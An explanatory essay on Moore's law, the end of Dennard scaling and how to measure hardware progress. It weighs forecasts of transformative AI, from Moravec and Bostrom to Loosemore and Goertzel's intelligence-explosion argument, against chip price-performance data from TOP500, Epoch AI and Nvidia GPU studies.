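# Moore's law, hardware progress and the timing of transformative AI

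## What is Moore's law, and what counts as hardware progress?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many of them. People also use the name loosely for the general tendency of computing to get faster and cheaper. Forecasters have long used this looser version to guess when computers would be powerful enough for advanced AI, and how quickly the AI would then improve. Both guesses depend on which quantity is doubling.

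### What Moore observed

Gordon Moore's magazine article *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) first brought the trend to a wide readership. Moore, who then directed research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, argued that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the cost of the silicon and its package. But a chip with more components is also more likely to have a fault, and past a certain point the cost of faulty chips exceeds the savings. So at any given time, a certain number of components per chip minimizes the cost of each component. In 1965 that number was about 50. Moore estimated that it had been doubling every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He based the projection on just five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the episode.

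In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore, by then at Intel, reviewed the industry's record. Annual doubling from a single transistor in 1959 implied a 65,000-fold increase over sixteen years, and the industry had roughly achieved it. Moore attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips and about 32 to finer lines, or 640 together. He attributed the remaining factor of roughly 100 to "cleverness" in circuits and devices, mostly ways of wasting less of the chip's surface. Cleverness had contributed more than either of the other sources, but Moore thought it was nearly exhausted and could add only another factor of four. He therefore expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

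Both statements are about the number of components per chip, not price or speed, though Moore did expect the cost of a component to fall to a tenth by 1970 and remarked that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit area. Later users defined the law more loosely. Intel's *Press Kit* now describes it as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), took it to mean that processor speed doubles every eighteen months, then admitted in a note that "it is not clear what, exactly, Moore's law says" and redefined it as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. That quantity is more useful for forecasting AI, but it has its own name, price-performance, so it is clearer to keep "Moore's law" for the transistor count.

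### Dennard scaling and its end

For about thirty years the difference hardly mattered, because smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. The reason is Dennard scaling, after the engineer Robert Dennard. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when a designer shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ and lowers the voltage by the same factor. The current falls by κ as well. Power is voltage times current, so:

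- power per transistor falls from VI to VI/κ²
- area per transistor falls from A to A/κ²
- power per unit area stays at VI/A

The transistor also switches κ times faster. Dennard and colleagues built devices at κ = 5, and their measured behaviour closely matched the prediction. A typical step in industry was κ = 1.4, so each new generation of chips could hold twice as many transistors, run them 1.4 times faster and get no hotter.

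The 1974 paper had already identified one property that did not scale, the small current that leaks through a transistor when it is off. Current leaks because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier that should stop them. How many cross depends on the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on. Leakage rises about tenfold for every 100 millivolts cut from the threshold, according to the US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Early thresholds were around 800 millivolts, so for decades designers could lower them and ignore the leakage. By the early 2000s, the leakage was too large to ignore. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) observed that supply voltages had barely fallen since the 130-nanometre generation of chips.

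Once the voltage could no longer be lowered, a circuit shrunk to half its area and run 1.4 times faster gave off as much heat as the full-sized circuit, so filling the other half of the chip doubled the heat. Designers had already been raising clock speeds (the number of cycles a processor completes per second) faster than Dennard's rules allowed, and Horowitz and colleagues report that power density had risen thirtyfold. The National Research Council puts the physical limit for cooling a processor with air at about 130 watts, and chips were close to it.

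So clock speeds levelled off. Measuring by clock rate, the National Research Council found that single processors had improved about a hundredfold per decade before 2004, and it expected only a doubling per decade afterwards. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares two Intel processors. The 2014 model ran at 4.0 gigahertz, marginally faster than its 2004 predecessor, but it had 1.4 billion transistors against 125 million, so Moore's law in the strict sense had carried on. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling the growth in transistors could not have lasted for decades, because the chips would have melted. That seems right for the period before 2004. Since then transistor counts have kept rising without it, but chipmakers have had to hold clock speeds down.

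Designers used the extra transistors to build more processors, or cores, on each chip and run them side by side. This saves energy because making a single core faster increases its power use more than its speed. The National Research Council compares Intel's i486 with the later Pentium 4, adjusted to the same manufacturing technology, and finds that the Pentium 4 is about 6 times faster but draws 23 times the power. The same electricity could in principle run 23 i486 cores, which together would have nearly four times the Pentium 4's output.

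Adding cores speeds up a job only if it can be split into parts that run at the same time, and a lot of ordinary software can't be. This limit held back desktop processors but mattered much less for AI, because neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, consist largely of matrix multiplications. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that the partial results of a matrix multiplication do not depend on one another, so they suit a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip with many simple cores that was originally designed for drawing images.

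### Four measures of progress

Once speed and transistor count no longer rose together, people needed a unit for measuring hardware progress. For AI, the basic unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. The amount of calculation, or compute, is measured in FLOP, and the rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

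| Measure | Usual unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | Transistors per square millimetre | What the transistors do and what they cost |
| Speed per chip | FLOP/s, in a stated number format | The chip's price and power use |
| Price-performance | FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar | Electricity and cooling, if only the purchase price counts |
| Energy efficiency | FLOP/s per watt | The chip's price |

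Transistor density, transistor cost and chip speed can move quite differently. Density has continued to rise, but the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011, as Sarah Constantin points out in *The Transistor Cliff*. A chip can also get much faster with the same transistors if designers arrange them better for the work. For example, in 2017 the leading AI chipmaker, Nvidia, added units called tensor cores to its GPUs. The first version multiplied two four-by-four matrices in one clock cycle, which amounts to 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

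Measured progress also depends on the number format. A computer can store a number in 64, 32, 16 or fewer bits. Using fewer bits reduces precision but increases speed, and halving the bits usually doubles the speed. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* notes that AI developers have been moving to shorter formats, so comparing an old chip at 16 bits with a new one at 4 partly measures the change of format. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that one popular estimate of GPU progress mixed formats in this way and was nearly double their own.

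In their data, the rate of progress depends heavily on the measure, even for a single family of chips. Across Nvidia's datacentre GPUs from 2007 to 2025, peak 16-bit speed per chip grew by 62% a year, but speed per dollar grew by only 41%, because the chips became more expensive. The rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory grew by 23% a year. All of these figures are theoretical maxima, and a chip runs below its peak speed when it has to wait for data.

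For the timing of AI, price-performance, the amount of computing power a dollar buys, is usually the most useful measure of hardware progress. Developers who want more compute can buy more chips, so what they can get for a given budget matters more than the speed of any one chip. But price-performance figures can leave out relevant costs. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses only peak 32-bit speed and purchase price, so it doesn't count savings on electricity. Where power is scarce, energy efficiency may limit developers more than price-performance does.

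### Doubling times

A quantity that grows at a steady rate has a fixed doubling time. If it doubles every d years, its growth over ten years is

2^(10/d)

If the doubling time d is two years, the quantity doubles five times in a decade and grows by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, which is equivalent to 41% a year. Because d is in the exponent, modest changes in it have a large effect on growth over a decade. With a doubling time of about eighteen months, the quantity grows a hundredfold.

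### Training, inference and effective compute

AI developers use compute in two ways. Training compute is the calculation that goes into producing a model, as the developer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit data. Constantin gives the accounting, which in slightly simplified form is

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Constantin puts it at 30 to 75% at best, since chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

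Inference compute is the computing needed to run the finished model, and the operator pays for it with every answer. Better chips make both training and inference cheaper, but so do other changes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the price of running language models at a fixed level of performance may be falling by a factor of between 10 and 1,000 a year, depending on the level. Chips offer only 41% more speed per dollar each year, so most of the fall must have other causes, such as smaller models that do the same work or thinner profit margins.

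Some of it is algorithmic efficiency, which means how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of AI performance. In image recognition, for instance, *Transformative AI and Compute* cites a 2020 estimate that the compute needed for the same result on a standard test had been halving every 16 months. A developer with better algorithms is in much the same position as one with more chips, and forecasters combine the two in a single quantity:

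effective compute = hardware price-performance × spending × algorithmic efficiency

This breakdown follows a 2020 forecasting model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Price-performance must be in FLOP per dollar here, which is the chip's speed per dollar multiplied by the time it runs. Multiplying this by spending gives physical compute, the number of operations the developer actually performs. Algorithmic efficiency is a multiplier relative to a reference year. It equals 1 in that year and 8 once the same result takes an eighth of the compute.

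Since the factors multiply, you can add their doublings together. If all three doubled every two years, effective compute would double every eight months. Over ten years it would grow by 32 × 32 × 32, or about 33,000, and better hardware would account for one of those factors of 32. The formula lists the factors separately, but they can influence one another. Companies may well spend more on chips because chips have become cheaper, in which case some of the growth counted under "spending" was caused by better hardware.

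### Transformative AI and the window

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The window is the time between AI with modest effects and AI with very large ones, and an estimate of it means little unless the forecaster names both ends. Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A forecaster who counts from the first commercially useful AI to transformative AI is estimating a different interval.

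Hardware progress might affect when transformative AI arrives, because training such a system may at first take more compute than anyone can afford, and cheaper chips would let someone afford it sooner. It might also affect the length of the window between modest and very large effects. If very large effects need, say, a hundred times the compute of modest ones, steady growth in price-performance would make that compute affordable after a predictable wait, which bigger budgets or better algorithms could shorten.

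## Where does the claim of a hundredfold gain in ten years come from?

A hundredfold gain in ten years is what a doubling time of eighteen months produces. Ten years contain about 6.7 periods of eighteen months, so the gain is

2^(10/1.5) ≈ 102

A gain of exactly a hundredfold needs growth of 58.5% a year. People who cite Moore's law have used three different doubling times, and the choice between them matters a great deal:

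| Doubling time | Growth per year | Gain in ten years | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 1,024 | 6.6 years |
| 18 months | 58.7% | 102 | 10 years |
| 24 months | 41.4% | 32 | 13.3 years |

Moore himself gave a doubling time of one year and later two, never eighteen months. The eighteen-month figure usually refers to speed or computing power, and it fits the era of Dennard scaling fairly well. If each new generation of chips arrives after two years with twice as many transistors, and each transistor is 1.4 times faster, a chip's total switching capacity grows 2.8-fold per generation, or doubles about every sixteen months. So a hundredfold per decade was a reasonable summary of the 1980s and 1990s. Nvidia's datacentre GPUs, whose speed per dollar rises 41% each year, belong in the bottom row of the table.

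### Moravec's estimate of the brain

In the late 1990s, forecasters used these doubling times to work out when a computer would match the human brain. For that they needed a figure for the brain's computing power, and an influential one came from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. The estimate has three steps:

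- The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
- A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina does. The result also depends on what you scale by. Moravec's paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neuron count would have led to 10¹². Moravec did scale by neuron count in an earlier version of the estimate and, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, got 10¹³.

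Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. To match that, an ordinary computer would have needed to run roughly 3 × 10¹² instructions per second (about 16,000 for each position), a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent evidence for that fraction, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

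At the time, the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of 10¹⁴, and Moravec expected their successors to be more than powerful enough ten years later. But he doubted that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one human. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. He had a historical reason to care about price. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI programs kept running at about one million instructions per second because researchers bought cheaper and cheaper machines.

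### Bostrom's dates

Bostrom took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower estimate and calculated an upper one from the brain's wiring:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal ≈ 10¹⁷ operations per second

A synapse is a connection between two neurons. The upper estimate assumes that a programmer has to simulate every neuron individually. The lower one assumes that a program can do the same job as a group of a thousand neurons with much less computation.

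The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Reaching 10¹⁴ from there takes six doublings, or six years at one doubling a year and nine years at one every eighteen months. Bostrom gave the range as 2004 to 2008. For the upper estimate, he gave 2015 with a twelve-month doubling time and 2024 with an eighteen-month one. (These dates fit the unrounded product above, 2.5 × 10¹⁷.) He noted that the latest data suggested a twelve-month doubling time, which gives a thousandfold gain per decade. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for their own machines with this much power.

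When computing power grows exponentially, a large error in the estimated requirement produces only a small error in the predicted date. Bostrom pointed out that raising the brain estimate tenfold would delay the hardware by just three to five years. But the error could be much larger than tenfold. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls the hardware requirements for running a copy of a human brain "radically uncertain". It cites a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom in which the estimates range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on how much biological detail the copy must include. At eighteen months per doubling, going from the lowest estimate to the highest would take 75 years.

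Matching the brain's abilities may take far less computing power than simulating how it works. In a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain. That figure lies between Bostrom's two figures, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still relies on it.

### How the dates held up

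Bostrom's dates can be checked against the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers twice a year by their speed on a standard test called Linpack. The comparison is loose because Linpack counts floating-point operations, while Bostrom's upper estimate counts bits passing between neurons.

His lower date was right. According to TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2004 to November 2007*, IBM's BlueGene/L reached 136.8 teraflops, about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, in June 2005. His upper date was also right if we use the rounded figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. China's Sunway TaihuLight came just short of that level in June 2016, at 93 petaflops (TOP500's *Highlights*, 2016), and the American machine Summit passed that level in June 2018, at 122.3 petaflops (TOP500, 2018). Summit's speed was about half the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷.

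Some later forecasts were less accurate. In 2000 Bostrom reported that IBM was planning a machine of more than 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 2005. According to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009*, Roadrunner was the first computer to reach that speed on Linpack, in June 2008. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* records that the 2008 roadmap gave 2019 as the date for a supercomputer of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, enough for one fairly simple kind of brain emulation. In 2018 the supercomputer Summit had an eighth of that speed.

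The growth of the fastest machine over three periods of about ten years, the last two of which overlap, looks like this:

| Period | Fastest at the start | Fastest at the end | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 to November 2007 | 1.5 teraflops | BlueGene/L, 478 teraflops | About 320 | 14 months |
| June 2008 to June 2018 | Roadrunner, 1.03 petaflops | Summit, 122 petaflops | 119 | 17 months |
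| June 2016 to June 2026 | TaihuLight, 93 petaflops | LineShine, 2,198 petaflops | 24 | 26 months |

LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, took first place in June 2026, according to TOP500 (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that it kept first place in November, when only 27 of the 500 systems on the list were new, the fewest ever.

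Bostrom warned in 1997 that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years, or after about 2012. He thought forecasters would then have to consider what was physically feasible instead of relying on the past trend, though he didn't claim that growth would stop. Both of his dates for the upper estimate, 2015 and 2024, fall after 2012. Supercomputers kept up the old pace for a few years after that year and then slowed down.

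But the list is an imperfect guide to hardware progress. It ranks whole machines regardless of cost, and some of the growth came from building bigger ones. BlueGene/L doubled its score twice in 2005 because its owners doubled its size twice. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* also points out that the clusters companies use for machine learning typically don't appear in the TOP500. So the recent slowdown was in scientific supercomputers, and AI developers may not have experienced a similar one.

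Getting the hardware dates right also did little to help Bostrom predict when the AI would arrive. His "wild guess" had been that neuroscientists would need fifteen years to learn enough about the brain for programmers to imitate it. In October 2005, when hardware had already passed his lower estimate, he noted that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI in recent years. By 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

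### Huang's millionfold

The hundredfold figure has since become a baseline for larger projections. In November 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the SC24 supercomputing conference in Atlanta that the industry was scaling computing power fourfold a year, according to a transcript by UniScribe. He said this projects to a millionfold increase over a decade (4¹⁰ is about 1.05 million), whereas Moore's law had achieved a hundredfold.

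A hundredfold is roughly what a buyer used to gain by waiting ten years for better chips. The fourfold yearly growth is in the computing power that the industry applies to AI, which companies can increase by buying more chips as well as better ones. Over ten years, that growth would compound to about a millionfold. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* puts the gain from a single GPU at a thousandfold over a decade, for running AI models. Even if that rate continued and applied equally to training, the industry would need another factor of a thousand, mostly from using more chips.

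The thousandfold gain also depends partly on simpler number formats, which contributed its largest component, a factor of sixteen. Without them, the gain is about sixtyfold, less than the hundredfold that Huang attributed to Moore's law. AI developers do benefit from shorter formats, but a four-bit format can't be shortened much further.

### Cheaper, faster or more capable

So far "a hundredfold" has referred to computing power. But people also apply the number to how fast a machine thinks and to how much it can achieve, and these are separate claims.

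In the most modest sense, a hundredfold gain means that computing becomes a hundred times cheaper, so work that used to cost $10 million now costs $100,000.

The claim about faster thinking applies once human-level AI exists. Bostrom argued that such an AI will think twice as fast if its owners move it to hardware that is twice as fast, and that after a few more doublings it will be a "weak superintelligence", with roughly the abilities of a human brain but much greater speed. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), he estimated that if speed doubles every two years, machines could think more than a hundred times faster than humans within fourteen years of human-level AI, since seven doublings make 128. He added that better software would probably shorten the wait.

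The hundredfold gain follows from cheaper computing only if a single AI can use the extra hardware to run faster. Suppose a human-level AI needs a $10 million machine, and the price of computing falls a hundredfold. The owner can now run a hundred copies at the original speed for the same $10 million. Running one copy a hundred times faster is harder. Clock speeds have barely risen since 2004, so most of the speedup would have to come from splitting each step of the AI's thinking among many more processors, which would then spend more of their time exchanging data. The hundred copies are useful, but they won't finish a job a hundred times sooner if each part has to wait for the one before.

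A hundredfold gain in capability is a much stronger claim, and it is hard to say what it would mean. Whether a hundred times more compute makes an AI proportionally more capable is an empirical question. The history of computing gives some reason for doubt. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, notes in a blog post that decades of eighteen-month doublings improved computing power roughly ten-billion-fold without fundamentally changing the nature of human existence. That is good evidence that more computing power alone need not have proportionate effects. It is weaker evidence about AI, because for most of that time computers could do very little of the work that requires general intelligence.

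### Loosemore and Goertzel's hundredfold intelligence

The claim of a hundredfold gain in ten years comes from *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), by the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel. The term "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at designing machines would design still better ones, and so leave human intelligence far behind. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with a broad range of human intellectual abilities. Loosemore and Goertzel's starting point is the first AGI that understands its own design and is good enough to work in an AGI laboratory. They call this level 1H, and define an explosion as a rise from 1H to 100H or 1,000H.

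Loosemore and Goertzel admit that nobody has a precise measure of general intelligence that extends beyond humans, so these numbers are loose. The numbers refer to the pace of research. At 1,000H, AGIs would make discoveries a thousand times as fast as humans do now, and an AGI scientist could get from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. Loosemore and Goertzel set no time limit, and they would call even a climb that took a century "an explosion of sorts".

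Most of the essay answers a list of possible bottlenecks that Anders Sandberg had posted to a mailing list, and several of the answers rely on faster hardware:

- **Slow experiments.** An AGI may have to wait for physical experiments before it can improve itself. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that speed increases of up to a thousandfold, in computer hardware for example, are "already expected" without any help from AGIs, so physical limits are unlikely to stop the rise.
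- **Complex software.** The AGI may find its own software too complicated to improve. In that case, they say, it could leave the software alone and develop faster hardware, because a thousandfold increase in clock speed would be enough for a significant explosion.
- **Bandwidth and the speed of light.** Signals inside the AGI may not travel fast enough. But neurons exchange signals only about once a millisecond, so an electronic system with a similar design could run perhaps a thousand times faster before communication held it back.
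- **Scarce hardware.** If the first AGI needs a supercomputer, its builders could perhaps make hundreds more but not a million within a couple of years. They would then have few copies of the AGI to put to work. Loosemore and Goertzel accept that this would slow the start, and expect falling hardware costs to remove the problem.

Loosemore and Goertzel's fallback on clock speed was already weak when they wrote. The National Research Council expected clock speed to double each decade, and at that rate a thousandfold increase would take a century. That would still count as an explosion by Loosemore and Goertzel's definition, though I doubt many readers would call it one.

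The argument from slow neurons is better because it doesn't depend on faster chips. A processor running at 4 gigahertz already completes four million cycles in a millisecond. A builder needs enough processors working together, and these become affordable as price-performance improves. So thought could conceivably become a hundred times faster even if clock speeds stay flat, provided the AGI's thinking can run in parallel.

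Getting from faster thinking to faster discovery takes another step. Loosemore and Goertzel say that at 1,000H the next thousand years of science and technology might arrive in one year, on the assumption that the speed of physical experiments doesn't become a significant factor. That assumption carries a lot of weight. Suppose a research project spends 90% of its time on thinking and 10% on waiting for experiments. If the thinking becomes a hundred times faster and the waiting stays the same, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

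1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9.2

To reach a hundredfold gain, the researchers would also have to cut the time spent waiting for experiments a hundredfold. Loosemore and Goertzel think that cleverer experimenters would find ways to do this. They observe that laboratories today complain that scientists are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow, and that it would be a strange coincidence if experiments had already reached their maximum speed. This is a fair reason to expect some improvement, but we can't tell from it whether the improvement would be twofold or a hundredfold.

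The missing time limit is a bigger problem for estimating the window. Loosemore and Goertzel compare an AGI that takes five years to double its intelligence with one that takes two months. They grant that society would have more time to adapt in the first case, but consider the difference in the underlying processes fairly minor. A hundredfold rise would take 33 years at the first rate and 13 months at the second.

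The 2012 book version of Loosemore and Goertzel's essay includes a reply by Peter Bishop, a professional futurist, who examined the assumptions and left the technical details to others. Bishop doubted that an AGI would have to understand its own design, since humans don't understand theirs and might build an AGI out of neural networks whose judgments nobody can explain. This is a good objection to calling self-understanding an "absolute prerequisite", but it weakens the conclusion less, because engineers can improve a neural network by training a larger one, or run it faster on better chips, without knowing how it reaches its answers. Bishop also thought that the explosion might begin with a team of AGIs rather than a single machine, which Loosemore and Goertzel partly allow for when they discuss communication between AGIs.

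Bishop's strongest point is that they never define an explosive rate. If humans build an AGI, it will have taken them some 50,000 years, and it will be the only case we have of one intelligent entity creating another, so he found a rise to 100H in a short but unspecified time "quite a stretch". That single case is a poor guide to what AGIs could do, because humans had no science or computers for most of that time. But he was right that the argument needs a rate. We can get one from hardware trends if we count speed of thought as intelligence and assume that AGIs don't accelerate chip design. With a doubling time of eighteen months, an AGI would go from 1H to 100H in ten years and to 1,000H in fifteen. With a doubling time of two years, reaching those levels would take about thirteen and twenty years.

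## How fast is AI hardware improving now?

The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, according to the research institute Epoch AI. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years and grows about 54-fold in ten years and a hundredfold in eleven and a half. The estimate covers chips sold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, and its 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, still shows 49%.

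### How Epoch AI measures price-performance

Epoch AI gathered prices and quarterly sales for 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, it divided the total computing power of the chips sold by the total amount spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) / Σ (price of chip × units sold)

Each chip therefore counts in proportion to the money spent on it, so a very good chip that hardly anyone buys has almost no effect on the result.

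"Performance" here means a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in its number format. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 16,000 trillion bit-operations, the same as one that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. Multiplying by bits is meant to keep a chip from looking better just because it uses a shorter format. Prices are in constant late-2025 dollars.

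On this measure, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025, a 2.5-fold gain in two and three-quarter years, or about 40% a year. The 49% figure comes from fitting an exponential curve to all twelve quarters, and that curve is steeper because growth was so uneven.

Until the middle of 2024, price-performance grew by 6% a year. Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200 made up about 70% of spending in the second quarter of 2024, and the H100's price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Then Nvidia released its next generation, Blackwell. The two main Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, went from 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later, and price-performance grew by roughly 100% a year. Compared with an H100 at its 2025 price, a GB200 has 1.76 times the performance per dollar and a GB300 has 2.33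 times.

So the three years of data contain only one complete change of generation. Epoch AI's longer comparison, between the GB300 and the P100 that Nvidia launched in 2016, provides a little more evidence. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation but has roughly 200 times the performance, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times higher. Over nine years, that is also an improvement of 49% a year.

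### What the rates come to in ten years

Over a decade, the rates found by different studies compound as follows:

| Rate | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain in ten years | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end of Epoch AI's interval | 66% | 1.4 years | 159 | 9.1 years |
| Epoch AI's central estimate | 49% | 1.7 years | 54 | 11.5 years |
| Doubling every two years | 41% | 2 years | 32 | 13.3 years |
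| Lower end of Epoch AI's interval | 36% | 2.3 years | 22 | 15 years |
| Doubling every two and a half years | 32% | 2.5 years | 16 | 16.6 years |
| A typical slow estimate from the 2010s | 21% | 3.7 years | 6.5 | 25 years |

A hundredfold gain in ten years requires growth of 58.5% a year. That rate is inside Epoch AI's interval but well above the central estimate, so the claim is optimistic, though not absurd. At the central rate, the gain would be a little over fiftyfold after ten years and would reach a hundredfold only eighteen months later.

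Epoch AI calculated the interval by resampling the twelve quarterly figures, so it reflects how far those figures scatter around the fitted curve but not the chance that the trend will change.

### Eighteen years of Nvidia chips

A longer record comes from the study of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs by Del Sozzo and colleagues. They collected specifications for 102 models released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential trend to each characteristic:

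| Characteristic | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Peak speed at 16 bits | 1.43 years |
| Peak speed at 32 bits | 1.67 years |
| Peak speed at 64 bits | 2.05 to 3.79 years, depending on the type of chip |
| Memory size | 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.4 years |
| Price at release | 5 years |
| Power consumption | 15 years |

Nvidia has concentrated on the short number formats that AI developers use. Its chips' 64-bit speed, which matters for some scientific work, peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has since fallen.

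Del Sozzo and colleagues also looked separately at the fastest chip of each year. These chips improved more quickly than the whole range, with 16-bit speed doubling every 1.32 years, but their prices doubled every 3.4 years instead of every five. As a result, their speed per dollar grew two to three percentage points a year more slowly.

The whole range's growth of 41% a year in 16-bit speed per dollar is not adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI's unadjusted rate is 45%, so the two estimates are only four percentage points apart, even though one covers three years and the other eighteen. That is fairly good evidence for a rate in the forties, but the estimates are not fully independent. They overlap in the last three years, and Del Sozzo and colleagues took some of their prices from Epoch AI's data.

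Memory has improved much more slowly. Memory bandwidth per dollar grew by only 7.8% a year, doubling about every nine years. Over ten years at these rates, 16-bit speed per dollar would grow about 31-fold and bandwidth per dollar about twofold. For programs that spend most of their time fetching data from memory, the gain would be closer to twofold. Shorter number formats help somewhat, because more numbers fit in the same number of bytes, but the current shortage of memory chips could make the problem worse.

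### Why the estimates differ

Number formats cause some of the largest disagreements between estimates. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated that GPU computing took about 17 years to become ten times cheaper for 32-bit operations, 10 years for 16-bit operations and 5 years for the 16-bit multiply-and-add operations that tensor cores perform. If these trends continued for a decade, computing would become about 4, 10 and 100 times cheaper, respectively.

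The hundredfold figure uses only about five years of data, and Nvidia introduced tensor cores in the middle of that period. AI Impacts itself suspected a "catching up" effect, in which designers were giving more of the chip's area to 16-bit work. They can't do that indefinitely. But the 32-bit figure is misleading too, because it leaves out the part of the chip that designers were improving most for AI. Our World in Data, whose series also uses 32-bit speed, notes that the chips may perform better in practice because developers typically train AI at lower precision.

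Epoch AI's multiplication by bit width doesn't completely solve this problem. It cancels the advantage of a shorter format only if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed, which isn't true of Nvidia's latest chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300, a close relative of the GB300, at 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second but 14,000 trillion 4-bit ones. Those speeds amount to 36,000 trillion and 56,000 trillion bit-operations a second. The P100 performed 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 304 trillion bit-operations. The B300 is therefore about 118 times faster than the P100 at 8 bits and 184 times faster at 4 bits.

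Epoch AI's figure of 200 fits only the 4-bit speed. With the 8-bit speed, the gain per dollar since 2016 would be about 22-fold instead of 37-fold, or 41% a year instead of 49%. Only developers who can run their models at 4 bits get the larger gain.

The choice of chips also affects the estimates. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave Epoch AI's earlier estimate. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticised Epoch AI's earlier work for giving a lot of weight to rarely used devices and for analysing tensor cores separately from a chip's ordinary cores, although the two compete for the same space. The two groups' estimates of annual growth in performance per dollar were almost the same at 32 bits (31% and 30%) but differed at 16 bits (41% and 30%), where tensor cores arrived first.

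Epoch AI's new method weights chips by spending, which addresses the first criticism. This change of method explains at least part of the rise from 30% to 49%, so the rise does not prove that hardware progress has sped up.

The rate of improvement also depends on what counts as the price. For an earlier comparison of leading chips, Epoch AI divided the cost of an eight-GPU server by eight, so the price per chip included networking and other equipment. Its 2026 estimate covers only the chip and the card or module that carries it. If the rest of the server gets cheaper more slowly than the chips do, a developer's total costs will fall more slowly than the 2026 estimate suggests.

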